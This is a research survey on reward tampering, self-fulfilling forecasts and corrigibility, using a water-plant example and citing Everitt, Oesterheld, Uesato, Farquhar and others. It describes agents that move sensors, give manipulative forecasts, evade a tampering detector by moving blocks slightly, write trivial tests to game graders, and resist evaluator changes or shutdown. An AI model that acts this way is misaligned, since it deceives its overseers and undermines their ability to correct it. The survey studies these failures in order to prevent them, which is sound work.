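There are now two honest forecasts, and each is correct if the plant publishes it:

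| Forecast | Chance that the tank runs dry | Average quadratic penalty | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.10 |

The second is a self-fulfilling prediction, which comes true partly because somebody made it. A forecaster that plans for its score will choose it because its quadratic penalty is less than a tenth of the first's. The error term is zero for both, so the whole difference comes from the unpredictability term, p × (1 − p), which the forecaster can now change.

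These penalties don't depend on how bad it is for a town to run out of water. If the alarming forecast had made people save water and cut the chance to 0.02, a forecast of 0.02 would still have been wrong, because forecasts below one half leave the chance at 0.3. But in a town where a reassuring forecast did bring the chance down to 0.02, the penalty would again be 0.0196, so the forecaster would be indifferent between a tank that is almost always full and one that is almost always empty.

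Checking the world model's record would not expose the problem. The tank runs dry on 98 per cent of the days when the model forecast a 98 per cent chance of it, so the model is excellent by the usual standard.

### Forecasts that are wrong on purpose

In the tank example the planning forecaster at least tells the truth. When the chance changes gradually with the forecast, it usually does not. Write P(f) for the chance of the event once the plant has published f, and P′(f) for the amount by which that chance rises for each unit added to the forecast. Setting the slope of the average quadratic penalty to zero gives

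f − P(f) = P′(f) × (f − ½)

The left side of the formula is the forecaster's error. For forecasts strictly between 0 and 1, the error at the best-scoring report is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or is exactly one half. If higher forecasts make the event more likely, the forecaster exaggerates, reporting too high a probability when its report is above one half and too low a probability when it is below.

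Suppose 0.7 is the only honest forecast, and raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the event's chance by a fifth of a point. The best-scoring forecast is then about 0.767, although the chance it produces is only 0.713. This lowers the forecaster's average penalty only slightly, from 0.21 to about 0.207, but gives readers a figure more than five percentage points too high.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the problem extends beyond the quadratic rule. For any strictly proper rule, they construct a case with exactly one honest forecast, in which a dishonest forecast scores better. This happens even when events respond only weakly to the forecast. They also prove that when the forecast's influence on events is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring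 forecast is almost never honest, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

One of their examples is a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. Under the formula they choose for this effect, only forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are honest, meaning that they match the chance of a run once readers have reacted. With the quadratic rule, however, the AI scores best by overstating the danger and reporting that a run is certain. That report raises the actual chance to 94.6 per cent and gives an average penalty of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10 or 90 per cent.

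To see how large such errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with 1,000 randomly generated linear functions for how a forecast influences the probabilities. In the 948 runs that finished, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.100. The simulations are highly simplified, and nobody knows how closely the influence of a real forecast resembles the influence they simulated.

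### Can a better scoring rule secure honesty?

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues give a rule that keeps the forecast's error as small as the designers like, provided they know a limit on how steeply the event's probability can respond to the forecast. The rule makes the stakes grow exponentially with the forecast probability, so that the gain from influencing the event is always small compared with the penalty for misreporting its probability.

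The exponential stakes make this rule impractical. For a target error of 0.01, by Oesterheld and colleagues' measure of distance, accuracy near two thirds has to matter about 11 times as much as accuracy near one half if the chance of the event can shift by a fifth of a point for each point the forecast changes. If the chance can shift by a full point, the ratio is about 130,000. A model trained under such a rule might predict badly wherever the stakes were low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect.

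The guarantee does not apply to the storage tank, where the chance jumps at one half and so has no limit on its steepness. Even if it did, it would not determine which honest forecast the forecaster chose. A rule of this kind still favours either the highest or the lowest self-consistent probability, whatever the consequences for the town.

With three or more outcomes, for every proper scoring rule there is some influence within the limit that leads to an error. When the limit is small, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to it.

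Both results concern rewards that depend only on the forecast and the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts. Strictly proper scoring rules still fail to deter manipulation in this model, but a simple class of other rules succeeds.

Boeken and colleagues have the forecaster give a conditional forecast, with one probability for each possible response to the forecast. This helps when no honest single forecast exists. For example, a forecast of rising Covid cases may lead a government to impose measures that stop the rise, while a forecast of few cases may lead it to do nothing, so cases rise. The plant's world model could similarly state the chance that the tank runs dry if the town rations water, and the chance if it doesn't. As long as the forecast affects the tank only through the decision about rationing, each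 probability has a correct value that the forecast cannot change.

The forecaster can still influence which response people choose, and therefore which of its forecasts are tested. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker has two actions, which succeed with probability 0.5 and 0.25, and takes the one with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the forecaster's average quadratic penalty is 0.25. If it instead reports 0.2 for the first action and 0.25 for the second, the decision-maker takes the second, and the average penalty drops to about 0.19. The false forecast is never penalized because nobody tries the first action. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions on how people respond, ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this.

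They offer two ways round the result. One is to reward the forecaster with whatever the decision-maker gains, plus a bonus for accuracy too small to make a worse action attractive. If success is worth 1 point in the example, the two actions differ by 0.25 points on average, so a bonus of at most 0.2 points would be small enough. The forecaster then has a reason to recommend the better action and to be accurate about it, though its forecast for the rejected action may still be wrong. But this makes the world model's reward depend on good outcomes again, which separate training was meant to prevent.

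The other way is to stop charging the forecaster for unpredictability. Suppose the plant publishes the same forecast f on n comparable days, and the tank runs dry on a fraction m of them. The penalty is

(m − f)² − m × (1 − m) / (n − 1)

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in m, so on average the penalty equals the squared error. Honest forecasts of 0.3 and 0.98 both have an average penalty of zero. The penalty therefore no longer gives the forecaster an incentive to empty the tank, but it also gives no incentive to keep it full. The method needs at least two comparable days for each case, and more for a steady score, which is difficult for rare events.

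Rubi Hudson proposes having several forecasters compete in a game where one's gain is another's loss, an idea Boeken and colleagues also mention. A forecaster then gets no advantage from a more predictable world, because its rivals can predict that world just as easily.

### Seeking predictions and seeking knowledge

A forecaster that can choose actions as well as publish a number has more direct ways to make its observations predictable. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent earns 1 point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. They argue that it will use the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent choose what it observes.

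The agent starts with many possible accounts of the world, each with a weight. Each wrong prediction rules out accounts that together have at least half of the remaining weight, so an account with a starting weight of one in a million takes about 20 errors to learn. The true account of a complicated world has a much smaller weight and may take thousands. But the agent can become confident that a delusion box exists while it is still making mistakes about everything else, because all the accounts that include a box together have more weight than the single true account. It then sets the box to produce a simple sequence and stops making mistakes. At the water plant, it would put the sensor in the tank of clean water and correctly predict "clean" forever.

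Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has nearly the opposite aim. It tries to rule out as many accounts of the world as it can by some distant date, so it looks for observations it could not have predicted. It learns nothing about the outside world from a sequence it has programmed into the box. Such a sequence rules out none of the accounts that include a box, so the agent can narrow them down further only by letting real observations through. Ring and Orseau argue, without a formal proof, that the best possible agent of this kind will not use the box consistently.

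Orseau gave a shorter explanation in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. Rewards are easy to fake, but an agent can't give itself new knowledge by manipulating its surroundings, because it already knows whatever it puts there. Orseau thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal that an agent can't fake in this way.

The first knowledge-seeking agent worked only in worlds without randomness. Orseau said that in other worlds it might stare at a detuned television forever. If the agent considers only deterministic accounts of the world, each speckle of static rules out half of them, so static looks like an endless supply of facts. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes the same defect in agents that seek high-entropy observations, which are hard to predict.

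Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, corrected this by allowing accounts on which some events are random and by changing what the agent values. It now values information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces its uncertainty about which account is true:

information gain = uncertainty before − uncertainty after

Suppose the agent thinks the plant's pipes are equally likely to leach lead or not, which is one bit of uncertainty. A speck of static on the television is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but it is equally likely to appear whether or not the pipes leach lead, so the agent learns nothing about the pipes from seeing it. A lead test that is right nine times in ten, whether or not the pipes leach lead, yields about 0.53 bits on average, so the new agent will run the test and ignore the television.

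*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised agents, puts agents that seek entropy and one that seeks information gain in a grid with a tile that produces random observations. The entropy-seeking agents get stuck watching the noise and fail to explore. The other agent ignores the noise and explores the rest of the grid.

Orseau and colleagues also prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids traps it could never escape. A prediction-seeking agent might enter such a trap on purpose because, as Orseau pointed out in the interview, prediction is perfect in a place where every observation is the same whatever the agent does.

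These are attractive properties for a world model, but an agent that valued only information would be terrible at running a water plant. It would care about producing clean water only until it had learned how, and it could learn a lot by varying the amount of lead in the water and tracking hospital admissions. David Manheim gives two similar examples in his comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment*. A self-driving car that doesn't know whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles an hour injures or kills should not experiment to find out. A medical system should not keep trying a treatment on patients just because it is very uncertain about the effects.

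The agent avoids traps only to keep learning, so its caution would not protect anyone else. Ring and Orseau note that their knowledge-seeking agent becomes somewhat more timid when its code is under threat of alteration. Shutdown also ends learning, so such an agent would have a reason to resist being shut down.

### Does ordinary training produce a forecaster that plans?

All of these arguments begin with a forecaster that chooses its reports or actions to get the best score. Experts disagree about whether training a world model on its errors would produce such a forecaster.

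In the comments on *Subsystem Alignment*, Scott Garrabrant describes the extreme case, in which the world model is a superintelligent agent whose goal is to make its map match the territory. It might first make the map slightly less accurate to trick whoever relies on it into giving it more control. It could then use that control to change the territory, since an agent that wants to minimise surprise has a reason to "destroy all the surprising things".

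Garrabrant calls this "pretty unrealistic", because engineers would more likely train a world model to match the territory better than any slightly different map would, which would not reward it for changing the territory. He thinks the danger could still return. In a small test where the system has no power over the world, a program that optimizes for a good match by any means behaves just like one that optimizes only for the best map, so a search might find either. But he expects a system that goes wrong to fail in a more random way, and thinks people would need to understand far more before they could build one that failed in this particular way.

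Steven Byrnes rejects the claim that error-driven learning favours worlds that are easy to predict. A person who expects to stand up and does has predicted correctly, and so has a person who expects to stay seated and does. Neither person has an error to learn from, so in his view the learning does not favour either action.

The mathematics of the quadratic rule bears this out. Each training step compares the forecast with an outcome that has already happened, and treats that outcome as given. The average slope that the training follows is

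2 × (f − P(f))

This is zero at every honest forecast, including both 0.3 and 0.98 for the storage tank. A forecaster that plans for its score follows a different slope,

2 × (f − P(f)) + P′(f) × (1 − 2f)

and the extra term, which represents the forecast's influence on the event, produces the exaggeration described earlier. Ordinary training leaves that term out.

Oesterheld and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. Under suitable conditions, repeated training on outcomes leads to an honest forecast, but more than one forecast can be honest, and arbitrary factors such as the starting point determine which one the training reaches. In the bank example, suppose the newspaper repeatedly replaces its forecast with the chance that the forecast produced. A first forecast of 50 per cent then falls to 10 per cent, and a first forecast of 70 per cent rises to 90 per cent.

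Other training methods restore the missing term. Policy-gradient methods and Q-learning, another way of learning from reward, try out forecasts and reinforce those that score well, so they also give credit for outcomes that the forecast helped to cause. Searching over training settings and keeping those with the best total score can do the same. The engineers at the plant could do this by accident if they ran one version of the world model in January and another in February, then kept the more accurate one. A version whose forecast of 0.98 caused the tank to empty would beat one that forecast 0.3. To avoid this, the engineers could score forecasts only on days when nobody outside the laboratory had seen them, in line with earlier proposals to have an AI predict situations it cannot influence. But they would then learn what happens when nobody reads the forecast, which is not quite what the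 town wants to know.

Even plain error-driven training can drift towards predictable worlds by chance. Byrnes's argument concerns the average push on the forecast, but individual outcomes still move it around. Suppose each day moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards what happened. A forecast of 0.3 crosses one half if the tank runs dry four days in a row, which has a probability of about 0.8 per cent. A forecast of 0.98 falls below one half only if the tank does not run dry for seven days in a row, which has a probability of about one in 800 billion. Over a few years the forecast would almost certainly end up near 0.98 and stay there, without any planning. Training with smaller steps reduces this risk by making the first crossing much rarer, but the forecast is still more likely to move from the less predictable world to the more predictable one than back.

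Abram Demski accepts that a system trained for accuracy could be free of such planning, but thinks that choosing the right errors to train on is not enough to ensure this. If the search covers a rich enough range of programs, some of them will be agents that use predictions as actions, and feedback about accuracy cannot rule out an agent that predicts well. Byrnes replies that designers could restrict the world model to something like a network of probabilities and leave the choice of actions to other parts of the system. They disagree largely about how much freedom a capable world model needs, and neither offers an experiment to settle it. Large neural networks can represent a vast range of programs, so they are closer to the case that worries Demski.

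Demski thinks a system that sought only accuracy would have to adjust its predictions to fit the world without trying to change the world to match them, so it would have to ignore the effects of its predictions. He thinks this would make it relatively safe in that it wouldn't empty the tank to improve its score, but dangerous in that it wouldn't avoid emptying it either. If people came to trust it widely, it could happen to make a harmful self-fulfilling prediction and keep making it with perfect accuracy.

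Demski therefore proposes that such systems alert their users when more than one forecast would come true, and leave important choices between forecasts to people. He also thinks the systems must take some responsibility for the incidental choices they make. Byrnes agrees that something should select among self-consistent forecasts, and suggests that a separate system in the human brain does this by judging expectations as good or bad. At the plant, the world model could give the chance as 0.3 if the town stays calm and 0.98 if it panics, but someone would still have to use something other than accuracy to decide which forecast to publish.

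## Can the agent be left with nothing to gain from tampering?

Even when the world model is trained for accuracy, the planner at the water plant can still gain by moving the sensor to the tank of clean water. The engineers could lock the sensor away, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defences. They and several other researchers have instead designed agents that could reach the sensor but would gain nothing by moving it.

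### Drawing the incentive

Everitt and colleagues look for tampering incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are drawings of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects. At the water plant, two paths lead from an action to the reward:

action → water quality → sensor reading → reward

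action → sensor position → sensor reading → reward

An agent can have an incentive to change something only if that thing lies on a path from the agent's action to its reward. The designers want the planner to earn its reward by changing the water quality, but the sensor's position also lies on such a path. Bolting the sensor down would remove the arrow from the planner's action to the sensor's position. The designers could also break the path at the other end, by making the planner's choices depend on something other than the readings it will later receive.

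A path does not prove that an incentive exists, though. If the evaluator gave every state the maximum score, the path would remain but the planner would have no reason to tamper. Proving the incentive requires an assumption about the size of the rewards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) assumes that tampering guarantees a higher reward at every later step than any honest action could earn. Under that assumption, an agent that maximises its total reward will tamper whenever it can.

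### Judging plans by the present evaluator

A planner that compares plans by the reward it expects to receive has a good reason to rewrite the reward rule so that it pays 100 points an hour. Suppose the planner instead applies its present evaluator to the states that its world model predicts. Rewriting the rule and neglecting the water now leads to a low score, because the present evaluator gives contaminated water a low score whatever the new rule would pay. At time k, the planner no longer maximises Σ Eₜ(Sₜ) but

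Σ Eₖ(Sₜ)

Here Sₜ is the predicted state of the world at a later time t, Eₜ is the evaluator in use at that time, and Eₖ is the one in use now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. They think Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose it, for his self-rewriting Gödel machines.

The planner could also leave the evaluator unchanged and falsify the observations the evaluator receives, as with Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposes scoring the state of the world that the agent's model infers, instead of the observations. His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), compares this with watching films, where what he sees on the screen changes his model of make-believe worlds but not his model of the real one.

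The water plant's planner already received its reward through a world model, but that model made its estimate afterwards, from the readings alone. Under the new design, the current world model scores each plan in advance. If a plan involves moving the sensor, the model can take that into account and predict clean readings but contaminated water.

| Option | True score | Estimated afterwards from readings | Predicted by the present world model |
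|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Selective treatment | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Moving the sensor | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The planner no longer has an incentive to move the sensor. But it now chooses selective treatment, because the world model doesn't include the lead, which the sensors don't detect either. The true score rises from 2 to 5, still well short of 8.

Everitt and colleagues explain why a blind spot like this can persist. Training a world model to predict observations encourages it to represent a fact only if some possible observation would reveal that fact. If no reading depends on lead, leaving lead out of the model does not make its predictions less accurate. Requiring the model to predict laboratory samples as well would encourage it to represent lead. The evaluator must also be able to interpret the world model's estimates, which is difficult if they are patterns of activity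 in a neural network. Otherwise, the planner might gain by steering the world into states whose estimates the evaluator misreads.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that his design needs an accurate model of the world, but replies that agents without one will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. His example is that he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a good reply for errors that hurt the agent, since those are likely to be discovered, but the error about lead benefits the planner.

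### Does the planner foresee its own correction?

Suppose the engineers are about to install a new evaluator that gives more weight to saving water. Under it, the planner would run the plant at half capacity, which the present evaluator scores at 6.5 an hour, compared with 8 for full treatment. The planner could block the change at a cost of 1 point. Over the next ten hours, a planner that foresees how the new evaluator would change its behaviour compares

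- blocking the change: 10 × 8 − 1 = 79
- allowing it: 10 × 6.5 = 65

and blocks it. This is the resistance to correction that Soares and colleagues described.

The designers can avoid this by having the planner calculate as if all its later actions would follow the present evaluator, even though they won't. It then calculates that allowing the change is worth 80, so it doesn't give up a point to block it. After the change, it plans by the new evaluator, so it may undo its own earlier work, for example by draining a reservoir it has just filled.

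Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's first reward function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The user corrects this function if the agent walks past, and the agent can change the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. If an agent instead judges by its current reward function and foresees changes to that function, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it judges the same way but ignores future changes, it neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles, so the user corrects its rewards and it gathers diamonds. These are the best strategies in a worked example, not the results of training.

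Because the planner ignores changes to its evaluator, it also doesn't protect the evaluator from accidents. If a contractor is about to overwrite the evaluator by mistake, and stopping them would lose the planner 1 point, it again compares 79 points for acting with 80 for doing nothing, and does nothing. This falls short of the upkeep that Soares and colleagues expect of a corrigible agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* instead tries to make accepting updates part of the goal itself.

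The training method may determine which kind of planner the designers get. Q-learning values an action as if the best available actions will follow it, so it may naturally ignore future changes. SARSA, a related method, values an action by what the agent actually does next, so some versions may foresee those changes.

Both versions need the evaluator to be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the evaluator, the planner might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The version that foresees changes also needs the evaluator to carry no information about the world. Otherwise, the planner might alter the evaluator just to learn something from the engineers' reaction.

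### Treating rewards as evidence

Judging plans by the present evaluator works well only if that evaluator is good. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent that starts without a fixed goal and learns one from its rewards. The agent assigns probabilities to many candidate goals and, after each reward, raises the probability of the goals that would have produced that reward.

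This isn't enough to prevent tampering. Suppose a chess-playing agent gives probability 2/3 to the goal of winning and 1/3 to the goal of losing. It can reach a neutral position, worth 0 under either goal, or it can lose, which is worth −1 if the goal is to win and 1 if the goal is to lose. It can also set its reward sensor to report 1 whatever happens. If it rigs the sensor and loses, it will observe a reward of 1 after a loss. Only the goal of losing fits that observation, so the agent will become certain that it was meant to lose. It therefore values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further restrictions, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

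The added restriction compares two predictions of the reward. One uses what the agent knows about the world, including the condition of its sensor, and the other uses only its beliefs about the goal. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action could lead to. If the agent rigs the sensor and loses, the first prediction is a reward of 1 with certainty, but the second gives that reward a probability of 1/3, so this is forbidden. The agent may still lose without rigging the sensor, but that has an expected reward of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

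Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of a permitted action depends only on the states it may lead to and on the agent's current beliefs about the goal. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. In their analogy, deciding to look for milk in the fridge should not change your estimate of whether there is any, but seeing the milk should.

One advantage of this design is that nobody has to list the actions that count as tampering. At the water plant, a planner that moved the sensor would expect a reward of 10 for contaminated water. Hardly any plausible goal would give that reward for contaminated water, so the rule would exclude the move. But the rule would permit selective treatment, because the world model predicts clean water and a high reward, and the planner's beliefs about the goal also predict a high reward for clean water.

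Everitt and Hutter ran a toy experiment with 20 states, which combined five situations with a reward sensor that was accurate, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. An ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent's rule permitted only states with an accurate sensor. The restricted agent worked out its starting beliefs about ten candidate goals from two states where its designers knew the sensor was accurate, so it relied on the same kind of guarantee as the safe states in the corrupt reward model. Both the experiment and the proof cover an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open what happens over a series of actions, and whether the two predictions must agree exactly.

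### Can the agent choose what it is taught?

An agent that learns its goal from people can tamper by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. The banker goal is worth 10 points and the doctor goal is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it asks the mother, and so picks its own goal without learning anything. The child would ask her even if doing so lost it a point under either goal, because 9 is more than 1.

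Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which goal it will end up with. An agent can still gain from tampering with a process that is not riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour a chess program will play, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the program can reverse the goal, so that it gets its reward when its opponent wins. "White wins" and "black wins" are still equally likely to become its goal, so the process is not riggable. But the program will reverse the goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

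One proposal is to make the learning process uninfluenceable, which means that facts outside the agent's control determine the goal, and the agent can only learn about them. A counterfactual is one way to do this. If the agent is told to pursue whatever goal somebody writes in an envelope in an hour, it can write the goal itself. If it is told to pursue the goal that somebody would have written had nobody switched it on, writing in the envelope achieves nothing, because its own message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

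Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a grid world version of the career example. Money gave a banker a reward of 10, a stethoscope gave a doctor a reward of 1, and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The ordinary agent adopted the goal named by the first parent it asked, and weighted the two careers equally if it asked neither. The counterfactual agent's goal was the career the mother would name, whether or not the agent asked her.

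| What the parents will say | True reward, ordinary agent | True reward, counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When the mother was certain to say "banker", the ordinary agent still walked over to ask her, because its goal changed only once it had heard the answer. When both parents would have said "doctor", it avoided them and went for the money. When it did not know what they would say, it asked the father because he was closer. In the table, the correct goal is the mother's answer, which is also the goal the counterfactual agent pursued, so the experiment shows the ways an ordinary learner can go wrong but doesn't test whether the counterfactual picks out the right goal.

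The counterfactual design puts heavy demands on the world model, which must predict what people would have said in a world that never existed. It can also make the agent ignore valid corrections. Suppose the planner at the water plant starts flooding a neighbouring field, and the engineers tell it to stop. They would never have given that instruction if nobody had switched the planner on, so the planner may disregard it. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, that process will almost certainly be riggable. The designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, which correctability was supposed to make unnecessary.

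Everitt and colleagues discuss another uninfluenceable design, in which the agent treats people's feedback as evidence of a fixed goal they have in mind. In the diagram for this design, every path from the feedback to the reward passes through the agent's later actions. The agent can therefore gain from changing the feedback only by making it more informative. This is mostly desirable, but an agent could make feedback more informative by forcefully interrogating its user. The designers must also specify how feedback relates to the goal, and if they specify this wrongly, the agent may dismiss good corrections as mistakes.

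To keep such an agent correctable, Everitt and colleagues suggest having it ignore future changes to the learning process, just as the planner ignored future changes to its evaluator. If the learning went wrong, the engineers could replace the process with one that used whatever evaluator they installed, and the agent would have no incentive to stop them.

### Rating one action while taking another

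Decoupled approval doesn't require an explicit world model. A supervisor rates how desirable an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account. In ordinary training on such ratings, the supervisor rates the action the agent has just taken, so an action that corrupts the ratings can raise its own rating. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy (its rule for choosing actions). The agent takes one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

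Suppose the planner is equally likely to treat the water, which deserves a rating of 8, or to tamper, which deserves 2. Tampering adds 10 points to whatever rating arrives next. In ordinary training, treating the water gets 8 and tampering gets 12, so the planner learns to tamper. With decoupling, the extra 10 points arrive half the time, whichever action the planner asks about. Treating the water then gets an average rating of 8 + 5 = 13, and tampering gets 2 + 5 = 7. The 6-point difference is the same as it would be without tampering, so the planner learns to treat the water even if the supervisor doesn't notice the tampering.

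The proof assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong for many real situations. An action might instead raise only its own rating, for example if the planner persuaded the supervisor that moving sensors was good practice. Suppose tampering adds 20 points to ratings of tampering and nothing to other ratings. If the planner tampers with probability p, the average rating for tampering is 2 + 20p, which exceeds 8 once p is above 0.3. A planner that tampered less often than that would still learn to stop, but one that tampered more often would learn to do it even more. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method could work under weaker assumptions if such actions were rare enough.

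The test used a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, so an agent could change its feedback by pushing or throwing a block. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback was ever wrong by more than 10 points.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
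| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

An agent whose training did not depend on the blocks had nothing to gain from tampering with them, but it also disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes and had a return of 14.8. The best decoupled agent therefore tampered no more than this agent did. But approval ratings without decoupling gave most of the improvement over ordinary rewards.

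The tampering detector caught all the tampering by an agent that had trained without it. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

The ratings in these experiments came from a network trained on the true rewards, so they were far more reliable than a human supervisor's would be. Decoupling keeps the planner's actions from inflating their own ratings, but it cannot correct a supervisor's mistaken beliefs. At the water plant, a supervisor who didn't know about the lead would still prefer selective treatment.

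### Planning only one step ahead

The agents that learned from approval without decoupling tampered only when they came across the blocks while collecting apples. They did not go looking for them, because they were myopic, meaning that they cared only about the rating for the present step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a training method on this effect. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to increase

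reward now + expected future rewards

while their method uses

reward now + approval

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues use an influence diagram to prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. Suppose the planner at the water plant needs one step to move the sensor and collects the false readings in later steps. It gets no credit for those readings when it moves the sensor, and engineers who see no point in the move will give it a low rating, so the planner has no reason to learn the trick, even if the engineers never work out what it would have gained. But if each step lasts a whole day, the planner can move the sensor and collect false readings within one step, and the protection is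 lost. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. The myopically trained model, which was trained with the same ratings, earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

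In another experiment, an agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw the box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then scored twice, whereas the fully myopic agent scored once, as intended. When the approval was less accurate, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task well, which brought them closer to the point where they learned to block the camera.

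The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. At the water plant, the engineers would have to rate an action without waiting for the readings that followed it. In a task involving loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the job and based the approval on the result. The agent learned to exploit the copy, and multi-step hacking returned.

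Myopic training doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. The programming model could still write code that recognised the expected tests and returned the right answers without solving the problem. Selective treatment at the water plant is also a one-step trick if the engineers rely on the same sensors as the planner. Myopic training also keeps the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have produced AlphaGo's move 37, which top Go players at first took for a blunder. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and patch.

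Their camera experiment used approval computed from a policy already known to behave well, but real overseers will be less reliable. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to hacking, and the difference between them was the approval. The comparison figures come from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released:

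| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Myopic, with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| Myopic, with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it rarely did the task either. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. He trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and reports a single run. With more training, it might have learned the task or begun to block the camera.

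## Can a goal be built that accepts correction?

A planner that judges its plans by its present evaluator gains nothing by moving the water plant's sensor, but it may still stop the engineers from replacing that evaluator. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" illustrates the general reason, which is that an agent can't achieve its goal if it is prevented from pursuing it.

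Designers can make the planner ignore future changes to its evaluator, but the planner then relies on an assumption that may contradict its own information. A better solution would be a goal that leads even a fully informed agent to accept correction. Most attempts to find such a goal start with the simplest correction, a request to stop.

### Compensating the agent for stopping

Suppose a day's work at the plant is worth 10 points to the planner, and a day when it has to stop is worth nothing. There is a 50% chance that the engineers will send a stop request. If the planner leaves the receiver for these requests plugged in, its expected score is 5 points. Unplugging the receiver uses up 1 point and leaves 9, so the planner unplugs it.

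The engineers could give the planner p points whenever they stop it. Leaving the receiver alone is then worth 5 + p/2 points. If p is below 8, the planner does better by unplugging the receiver. If p is above 10, it does better by provoking a stop, for instance with a false alarm. Only a p between 8 and 10 prevents both, and this range shrinks as the planner loses fewer points by unplugging. If it lost 0.1 points, p would have to be between 9.8 and 10.

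Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 and Soares and colleagues examined in 2015, sets the payment at what the agent would have expected from carrying on, here 10 points. The planner then expects 10 points however likely a stop is, so it has no reason to prevent or provoke one.

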